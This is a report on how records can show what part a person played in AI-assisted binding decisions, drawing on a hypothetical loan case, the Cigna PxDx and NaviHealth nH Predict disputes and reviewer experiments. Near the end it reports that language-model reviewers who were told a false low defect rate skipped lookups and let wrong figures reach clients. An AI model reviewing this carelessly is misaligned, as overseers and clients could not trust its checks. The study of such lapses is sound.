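# Auditable causal chains for AI-assisted decisions: how to show what part a human played in a binding outcome

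## What a record of human involvement would have to show

Banks, insurers, trading firms and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about people and money, for example by scoring loan applications, flagging insurance claims, placing trades or starting payments. The usual safeguard is a person who looks at what the system proposes and confirms it before it takes effect. An outsider has little way of knowing whether that person did anything useful, and often has only the organisation's assurance to go on.

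One proposed remedy is to keep an auditable record of the causal chain behind every binding outcome. A *binding outcome* is a decision that changes someone's rights, money or obligations unless someone reverses it, and its *causal chain* is the sequence of human and automated events that produced it. The record would have to let an outsider check which person acted, what that person saw and could do, and whether their action affected the outcome.

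Some critics think records of human involvement are impractical for decisions that a company makes by the million. Others think they are misleading, because a neat record can make a formality look like judgement. These critics would hold the system's owner responsible, whichever employee clicked to approve the decision. How far the critics are right depends on what such a record can establish, and a small case shows the difficulty.

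### A refusal in six seconds

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a model to assess personal loan applications, and the lender's rules require a loan officer to confirm each refusal before it is sent. The model recommends refusing an application. The recommendation appears on an officer's screen, she clicks "confirm" six seconds later, and the software sends the refusal.

The lender's log records the decision in one line, which gives the officer's user name, the application number, the time of the click and the word "approved". That word refers to the recommendation, so a refused loan is also logged as "approved". The six seconds she took can't be worked out from the log, because it doesn't record when the recommendation reached her screen.

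The larger omissions concern the officer's situation. The line in the log would be the same whether her screen showed the whole application or just a score and a red bar. It also doesn't show whether the "reject" button worked like the other one or required a written justification and a supervisor's consent. She may have read the file that morning for some other reason, in which case six seconds was enough, or a colleague may have been using her account.

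James Alan Miller, writing for the trade publication TechTarget, says ordinary business software records what happened, when, which user or system did it, and whether someone approved it. For decisions that AI has helped to shape, he wants the record to show more, including the evidence available, what the AI summarised or scored, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer accepted, edited or escalated, and who owned the result. His main example is hiring. A recruiter who reads a software-written summary of an interview still makes the choice, but starts from the software's account of the candidate.

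Miller reserves the term "audit trail" for the thinner kind of record. From here on, this report uses the term in a wider and more useful sense: an *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of events from which an outsider can reconstruct how an outcome came about. The lender's line falls short of that. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of cooperating software agents, similarly distinguishes a log, which is whatever a program happens to emit, from an audit record, which is evidence with rules for its retention, access and integrity. The design also treats a human decision as evidence, with six things to record: the approver's identity, their authority, the information presented to them, the decision, the time and any modifications. The lender's record includes three of these six items.

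### Gates and switches

The officer's click is an *approval step*, a point at which a process waits for a person to confirm. Most people would also call her a "human in the loop", but that label is broad. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that people apply it both to an annotator who labels training data for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux propose sorting such arrangements by causal structure.

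Baum and Laux define a person as *in the loop* of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce any decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the process by default produces decisions without outside intervention, but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override the result. An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, has a level at which the computer acts if the human approves, followed by a level at which the human has a limited time to veto. On that scale, the difference is one more step of machine authority, but for Baum and Laux it is a change in the kind of causal role the person has.

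The loan officer is a gate, since they count a mandatory sign-off as one "however routine" it is. A small change to the lender's rules could make the officer a switch instead, for example if refusals went out at midnight unless the officer stopped them. A time limit can have the same effect without anyone quite intending it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* treats the absence of an approver as a failure that needs an explicit policy, such as a substitute approver or a safe fallback. If the lender's policy instead let the recommendation stand after a day without an answer, the officer would be a switch with a day's delay.

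The classification also depends on which process is being classified. If the lender's model grants loans by itself and only refusals need the officer's confirmation, the officer is a gate for refusals and at most a switch for grants. A record that describes all of the lender's loan decisions as "human in the loop" would be wrong about the grants.

Both definitions describe a person's role in a process across all the outcomes it can produce. A disappointed applicant cares about one outcome, and a person with a role in the process may not have been part of it. Baum and Laux count a person as part of a particular outcome when their contribution was a necessary element of the chain that produced it. In this sense, a gate is part of every outcome, while a switch is part of only the outcomes it changed. If the midnight officer stops one refusal out of 400, she is causally part of that applicant's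 outcome but not of the other 399.

Still, she could have stopped any of them. A *human link* therefore has to be defined broadly, as a point in the causal chain at which an identifiable person did, or could have done, something that affected the outcome. In Baum and Laux's account, a person who deliberately lets a decision pass makes no causal difference to it but is not idle, because they would have resisted a defective one. An officer who studies 399 refusals and lets them stand leaves no trace of having done so, which makes her indistinguishable in the record from an officer who never looked at them.

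A person on the loop can act before, during or after operation. The table applies the distinctions to variants of the invented loan case.

| Position | Arrangement at the lender | Part in an individual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | No refusal goes out until an officer confirms it | Necessary for every refusal |
| Switch, during operation | Refusals go out at midnight unless an officer stops them | Necessary only where she steps in |
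| Switch, afterwards | An officer reads a week's refusals and can have the model adjusted | None in refusals already sent; affects later ones |
| Switch, in advance | A credit committee forbids the model to refuse anyone on certain grounds | None in any single refusal; limits all of them |

Delay alone does not distinguish these rows. If the lender held a week's refusals until Friday and an officer could still withdraw any of them, she would be acting during operation, because the refusals would not yet have taken effect.

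The last row matters for the dispute about who should answer for a decision. The credit committee may have more influence over who gets a loan than all the officers together, but no one on the committee or at the company that built the model would appear in a log of individual refusals. Baum and Laux borrow two terms from European law for the organisations involved. The *provider* develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, here the lender, uses it under its own authority. Someone who wants to hold the system's owner responsible, rather than whoever clicked, can fairly say that the owner had most of the control.

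### Why a necessary click proves little

A *counterfactual test* asks whether the outcome would have differed if the person had acted differently. The officer passes this test easily, so it may not be enough to settle what part she played in the refusal. No refusal would have gone out if she had not clicked. If she had rejected the recommendation, assuming she could, the applicant might have got the loan.

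If a short script replaced her and pressed "confirm" six seconds after each recommendation arrived, it would also pass the first half of the test, since nothing would go out without it. But every refusal would be the one the model recommended. The script would be necessary for a decision to be issued but would have no influence on what was decided. Distinguishing the officer from the script requires knowing whether she would have acted differently on a different file, which a single click cannot show.

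So causal necessity is too weak a test. Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion about oversight. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, does not thereby become an overseer. In their sense, an overseer has systematic preparation and can consciously monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. The FedScoop commentary *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer can satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

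Counting only disagreements as evidence of human involvement would also be a mistake. An *override*, a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, is good evidence that the reviewer did something. But a careful reviewer with a good model will mostly agree with it, so the absence of an override is poor evidence that she did nothing. Her agreement looks just like *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval by a person in the loop degrades into rubber-stamping as the volume of cases grows. It recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, that someone audit a sample of the agreements, and that reviewers form a judgement before they see the recommendation. The last measure would improve the record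 most, since it leaves two opinions to compare. Researchers have also tried to quantify a person's share in a decision, as in the ResQu model.

Even a good log would not capture all of the system's influence on a reviewer. Baum and Laux separate reviewers who could reach the same judgement independently from reviewers whose judgement depends on how the system represents the case. An officer who reads the payslips before looking at the score can act as an independent check, but one whose whole idea of a risky applicant has formed over years of looking at the model's scores is a weaker check, even when she overrules it.

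### Where stricter tests come from

One stricter standard came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", without a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, with two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

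The word "tracing" comes from philosophical work on responsibility, where the stock example is a drunk driver. He cannot control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person at two times to many people and a machine. They argue that control requires more than presence in the loop, since the person may have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to press a button when a light goes on. They add that even a person who makes a substantial causal contribution lacks control if they cannot understand what the system can do.

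In their account, one person has to meet both halves of the tracing condition. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the condition. A lender could have the same gap. Its data scientists might know that the model does badly with self-employed applicants but think the officers are responsible for refusals, while the officers accept that responsibility but think the model is sound. The log would show a named officer for every refusal, but the tracing condition would still not be met.

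The literature on reviewability covers what would need to be recorded. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start from English administrative law, in which courts reviewing a public body generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the result was right. For example, an official may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues borrow this approach without proposing to impose public-law standards on private firms. It lets a reviewer assess much of a decision without understanding the inside of the model.

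They divide an automated decision process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and ask what someone might later need to know about each. When the model is used, this includes its inputs and outputs and how the software presented information to the user. They insist on recording "what actually occurs" because daily practice tends to diverge from written procedures. The lender's rulebook may require officers to read each file, but an outsider can learn very little from that rule about what happened in the six seconds.

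In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues note that recording everything takes vast storage, creates privacy risks for the people concerned, and can overwhelm the reader. But a partial record may suggest that a problem lies in the wrong place. They say information should be relevant to whoever is owed an account, accurate (which for them includes complete), proportionate and comprehensible. They would start the record well before the officer's click, with the purchase of the system and the definition of its task. Their framework therefore gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

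What a record should show also depends on why the person is there. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use a broad definition that takes in anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, effective or not, including people whom Baum and Laux would place on the loop. They identify nine roles for which a policymaker may want such a person:

- correcting errors, bias or a bad fit with the circumstances
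- acting as a backstop when the system fails
- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the person affected
- carrying responsibility
- standing in as a sign that someone has done something about automation
- slowing the process down
- preserving a human job
- linking the system to its users

An officer who spends six seconds on a case does some of her job if that job is to slow the lender down, whatever she reads, but probably not if it is to catch errors. Human correction can be valuable. Crootof and colleagues cite a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud, where an audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. But 44 per cent is still a very high error rate, and a log of those cases could have shown a human reviewer in every one.

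A record can do harm when the human's role is to carry responsibility. A person with the power, information, judgement and time to decide may fairly answer for the result, but a person without them can become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs elsewhere. Crootof and colleagues point to sixteen known instances in which Tesla's driving software handed control back to the driver less than a second before a collision. An accurate log of such a crash would show the human in control at the moment of impact. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many humans in the loop serve mainly as "proof of work", whether or not the work took place. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly criticises AI developers for offering human oversight as reassurance with too little examination of what it involves.

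### Seven questions

To address these worries, a record would have to show the person's situation, what they did, and whether the record itself is reliable. Seven questions cover these points and are the standard for assessing every case that follows.

1. Who acted? The record should identify a person, not just an account or a team, and the authority under which that person acted.
2. What did they see? It should preserve what was in front of the person at the time, and make clear where the system had summarised or selected.
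3. What could they do? The person needs a practical way to refuse, change or escalate, with the time and standing to use it.
4. Did they examine the case? Time spent, documents opened and reasons given are all evidence of this, though none of them is conclusive.
5. Did it make a difference? This is the counterfactual test, put to the content of the outcome and not only to whether an outcome issued.
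6. Is the record unaltered? A *tamper-evident* record lets a reader detect a later change, though it may not prevent one; software designers have ways of building this in.
7. Is it complete? A true record with events missing can mislead as badly as a false one, and the missing events may lie well before the approval.

The user name in the lender's line partly answers the first question, but the line contains nothing usable on the rest. The lender could keep such a line for every refusal and perhaps meet a legal duty to keep logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that under European law, a record may satisfy the letter of a logging duty without supporting a finding that effective oversight was possible.

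To keep a better record, the lender would have to store the screen as the officer saw it, the time it appeared, the documents she opened, the options she had and her reasons. This would mean holding a lot of data about the applicant and closely monitoring the officer, which may be justified for a mortgage. For small personal loans, the lender might learn more from a blind second review of a few hundred refusals a year. That review would show how often officers catch a bad recommendation, but not whether anyone had read a particular applicant's file.

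## Health insurance refusals signed by doctors

The loan officer needed no special training to click "confirm", but in many American states, one of a health insurer's doctors must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The patient may then get a letter with that doctor's name at the bottom. The name does not necessarily show what part the doctor played in the decision. At Cigna, for example, doctors signed refusals in large batches. At NaviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for several insurers, doctors signed off on ending payment after a software tool had predicted when each patient would be ready to leave. Both companies say that physicians made the decisions, and lawsuits over both systems were still under way in late 2026.

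### How PxDx worked

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The doctor was right, but Cigna, which managed the health plan at van Terheyden's company, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, a medical director at Cigna, signed the refusal letter. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum in March 2023 that Dopke had refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month of 2022.

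The system behind these refusals was PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software checked whether the diagnosis on an incoming claim was listed for that procedure. If it was, Cigna could pay automatically. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a medical director as a proposed refusal, and the director signed off on such claims in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

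Each director was a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, since no refusal went out without a signature. Cigna had the directors sign in batches to reduce costs. An ordinary refusal went through a nurse and then a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims until batch signing made them worth refusing. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing every refusal manually would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

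In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it was then paying for without looking at the file. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna went ahead. Like the lender's credit committee, the people who made that decision probably had more influence on the outcomes than the doctors who signed the refusals, but a log of individual refusals would leave them out.

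### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Cigna tracked how fast its doctors worked. Each medical director received a monthly spreadsheet scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Internal documents reviewed by ProPublica show that the doctors signed over 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Dopke signed 121,000 in January and February, and two of her colleagues signed more than 80,000 and 63,000.

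ProPublica published only totals and averages for timing, not start and finish times for individual claims, so nobody can tell from its reporting how long Dopke spent on van Terheyden's blood test. But the average limits how many claims the doctors could have reviewed carefully. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time on five-minute reviews and none on the other claims, they would have reviewed 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent. If the true average was ten times as long, the limit would be 4 per cent. An outsider can therefore conclude that nearly every claim got a very short look, but cannot tell which ones were the exceptions.

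Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' claims even if it were correct. It takes this position in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides in a class action submitted to a federal court in California. Cigna does not give its own average in the report.

### Cigna's reply: a check on payment

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so they never stop anyone from getting care.

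In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and calls it a claim review process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. In the joint report, Cigna says the process sends claims without the required diagnosis code to a medical director, who reviews the procedure, the code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approves the refusal if they agree with it. The company argues that the doctor can work quickly because the coverage policies already reflect the scientific literature. It also says that its letters give the specific reason for each refusal and explain how to appeal, and that its medical directors can and do reverse refusals when a patient supplies better information.

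This is a fair defence of checking codes. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing the two takes seconds and hardly needs a doctor. But it also makes the doctor's signature less informative, because the policy has determined the outcome before the doctor signs. The letters also gave patients a different reason, that a treatment was not medically necessary, which is a judgement about a person's care.

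When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found it justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds and still applied much the same rule, so time spent on a case is weak evidence that the reviewer would have departed from the system's answer. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so appeals could correct only a small part of the problem.

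### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

The record of the doctor's part is fuller at NaviHealth. The company works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date.

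Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, reconstructed one case from company records, medical notes and a judge's ruling. Their investigation began with a tip from an employee at a small nursing home, according to the Goldsmith Awards' summary, *Denied by AI*.

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, went into a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. NaviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for coverage repeatedly referred to this prediction. Two days before the refusal went out, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days again and found that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

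Her pain that month was at the top of the scale, according to medical notes. She could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had used up her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money.

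So the file held a physician's finding and part of the reasoning, far more than a log entry would. It shows that the director knew the prediction and used it as support, but it can't show that the director would have decided otherwise without it. The timing also has an innocent explanation, because if the tool is accurate, many patients will be ready to leave close to the predicted date. The evidence against the decision is in the medical notes, which describe a woman who clearly wasn't ready.

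UnitedHealth had no part in Walter's case, because it didn't buy NaviHealth until 2020. Ross and Herman describe a similar case from the summer of 2020 in which the insurer was UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm. nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days of care. A couple of days after the predicted date, notice came that payment had ended, while staff still had to move her in a hoist. She lost her first two appeals, including one to a reviewer outside the company, before a judge ordered payment in full.

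### Targets that reward agreement

Two cases are too few to establish whether NaviHealth's doctors generally followed the tool. That would require comparing predicted and actual stays across many patients, which NaviHealth itself did to assess its staff.

Its case managers gathered patients' records, ran nH Predict and recommended either more care or a refusal. A physician then made the final decision. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers in 2022 had to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the number of days nH Predict had projected. In 2023 the limit was 1 per cent.

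The target applied to a case manager's patients taken together. If the tool allotted ten patients 100 days, they could use 101. A case manager who obtained ten extra days for one patient would need the other nine to leave a total of nine days early. The target allowed some slack, because the 2023 figure included patients who left early to recover at home or went straight back to hospital.

A low override rate is always weak evidence about a reviewer, and it is almost no evidence when the employer penalises disagreement. Former case managers told STAT that they could be disciplined, and possibly dismissed, for missing the target, and that NaviHealth turned down most of their requests for longer stays. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including that target, and for filing documents late.

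As far as the documents show, the target did not apply to the physicians, but it could affect the recommendations they received. A physician who sees a recommendation to refuse may not know that the case manager wanted to ask for another week and decided against it. Some physicians may also not have read the notes closely. When staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at NaviHealth told the reporters that the company was unaware of the complaint and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

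More physician involvement could reduce a patient's chance of approval. Until November 2023, NaviHealth's rules barred frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes and required them to send those requests to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth disputes this and says the cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise. It also says it does not know its own refusal rates, so it could not show that the employees were wrong.

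UnitedHealth and NaviHealth deny the broader charge. NaviHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, only as a guide for telling providers and families what help a patient may need. According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a spokesman called the predictions "estimates only", while the company's website advertised savings for health plans. UnitedHealth told STAT that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria, and denied rewarding staff for using a tool to deny care. NaviHealth said the 1 per cent target was one of several measures, that missing it prompted a supervisor to look into why, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

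Much of this is compatible with what the former employees said, because a doctor can make every final decision while the company steers the recommendations towards the tool's date. Walter's file is harder to reconcile with the claim that the tool plays no part in coverage decisions, although the file predates UnitedHealth's ownership of the company.

### What the law asks a physician to do

Several American laws require more than a signature. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone, and that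 a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to AI in health insurance generally. A software tool may not itself refuse care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Regulators may inspect the tool. The PxDx refusals of 2022 predate the law, so the patients suing Cigna rely on an older provision in the same section of California's Health and Safety Code, which they read as requiring physicians, not computers, to decide what is medically necessary.

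These rules describe what the physician must consider, but they do not set a minimum review time or require a particular record of the review. The obvious way for an insurer to prove compliance is with a dated assessment that refers to the patient's current condition. Walter's file contained something close to that. The medical director cited the prediction but also wrote that Walter had recovered enough, so the decision did not rest on the prediction alone. Only someone who compared that finding with her medical notes could see the error.

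The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that directors would struggle to meet the state's standard of objective and flexible review if they were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output. To establish whether they were, the regulator would still need evidence of what the directors did. European courts have faced a similar question about credit scores.

### What the lawsuits have brought out

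Both surviving lawsuits depend partly on what the companies promised. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let part of the Californian case against Cigna proceed in March 2025 because Cigna's terms require a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The surviving claims allege unfair competition and a breach of Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests. The judge dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, he found that nothing in the patients' plans required coverage of their treatment or prohibited a system like PxDx.

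InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six patients dropped out after Cigna produced a sworn statement from one of its own doctors and the judge agreed that the three could not claim PxDx had refused their treatment. Patients who want to know whether PxDx handled their claim thus depend largely on the insurer's files.

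By August 2026, two patients remained as plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) the parties filed that month, Cigna had disclosed nearly 2.1 million pages. Lawyers had questioned eight Cigna witnesses, in sessions shared with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, and planned to question a remaining company representative in mid-October. Under the parties' proposed schedule, the patients would ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

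The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023, and their case has produced the more detailed ruling on records. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will decide insurance claims, and the surviving contract claims concern whether the company did as it said. The company wanted to limit the evidence at first to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases, but the court refused.

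In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to hand over:

- policies and training material for nursing-home claims since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict
- documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they designed it to supplant physicians
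- projected savings on care after hospital, and records of government investigations into its use of AI for such claims
- evaluations, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care
- documents from the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the names of the board's members
- the names of the medical directors and care coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients

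Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, so the families can study how UnitedHealth used nH Predict but probably can't test whether its predictions were sound. The figure of 300 was a compromise. UnitedHealth had identified only the doctors who reviewed the named patients' claims, and said a full list would cover thousands of current and former employees. Elkins also cited a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. That increase fits the families' account, but it doesn't show how much was due to the tool rather than to the policies and staff that came with it.

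The court later gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the records (*Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026) and moved the deadlines for evidence and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence, based on regulated rates, more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether physicians or nH Predict made the decisions.

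### The seven questions

The table sets out what evidence exists on each question, and where it came from.

| Question | PxDx | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The medical director who signed the letter | A medical director; the names for 300 patients only by court order |
| What did they see? | Disputed: codes and policy according to Cigna, no patient records according to former staff | The prediction, which Walter's file cites; how much else they read is unclear |
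| What could they do? | Decline to approve a refusal, on Cigna's account | Approve more care; leaked documents show pressure on the case managers below them |
| Did they examine the case? | Leaked averages suggest hardly ever; Cigna disputes them | Former staff doubt it for some reviewers; the company says it trains them to |
| Did it make a difference? | No published rate of disagreement with the software | No known refusal rate; targets make agreement hard to interpret |
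| Is the record unaltered? | Depends on Cigna's own copies | Depends on UnitedHealth's own copies |
| Is it complete? | The decision to put a test on the list is missing from the refusal letter | The targets are missing from the patient's file |

Critics who would hold the owner responsible can find a lot of support here. The most damaging evidence concerns a list, a scorecard and a staff target, all of which managers controlled. Better notes from each doctor might have changed little at Cigna, which already had figures on the speed of the reviews. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The system ran for more than a decade before anyone outside the company saw the figures.

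## Experiments with people who review AI advice

Nobody has published how often the doctors at Cigna or NaviHealth should have disagreed with the software, which makes their agreement hard to interpret. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors in the advice. They then know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept it and compare the people who catch the errors with those who miss them.

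Earlier experiments found that even specialists often accept wrong advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. A log of their final ratings would show many agreements with the tool, but a reader could not use it to distinguish the justified agreements from the others.

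### Frequent overrides and biased choices

The experiment closest to the loan officer's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

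About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men strongly, and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals largely disregarded the tool. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the tool. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

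Yet the generic model still led professionals to discriminate against women. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, a preference that disappeared with the fair model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its advice matched them.

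A log of these choices would have looked reassuring because it would have been full of overrides. Only a comparison with professionals who had no tool revealed the tool's influence, and the record of a single decision can't contain that comparison. A lender could make a similar comparison by hiding the score from officers on a random sample of files.

The stakes were small. The professionals earned about four to six euros on average, and "hiring" meant betting on how well someone did mental arithmetic. Some participants also objected to the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice. In interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's view and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the advice. That fits the NaviHealth case, where the employer guided its case managers by setting a target.

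### What careful users did on screen

A more detailed log might pick up differences that a list of decisions misses. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, pasting and pauses of 77 people from two universities as they worked with a chatbot. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, such as wrong admission prices, and to defend them if challenged. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by how many of the planted errors remained in the participant's finished work.

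In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to scroll through the instructions near the start, before turning to the chatbot, and one of them reported having "a rough outline in my mind". Pauses were harder to interpret, because in the ranking task one small cluster of people who relied heavily on the chatbot stopped for a long time, asked it a question and still accepted its answer.

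A full log would therefore have helped to separate the two groups, but not reliably enough to judge one person. Every participant received faulty advice, and the researchers did not assign them to read carefully or carelessly, so early reading may just be something careful people do. The patterns also varied by task. Software sorted the recordings into 154 clusters, of which 54 passed the researchers' checks and only 18 were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. A loan officer who only clicks "confirm" would leave far fewer traces than someone writing a travel plan.

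In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), lookups more clearly distinguished reviews that caught errors from those that missed them, although the reviewers were apparently language models rather than people. They checked drafts for wrong figures. When the experimenters told them that 3 per cent of drafts were defective but the true rate was 30 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figure through. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they retrieved a line exposing it, and all 16 missed errors were in reviews where they retrieved no such line. People can open a document and skim past the relevant line, so lookups would probably be a less reliable sign of a caught error in an office.

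### Reliance that builds up

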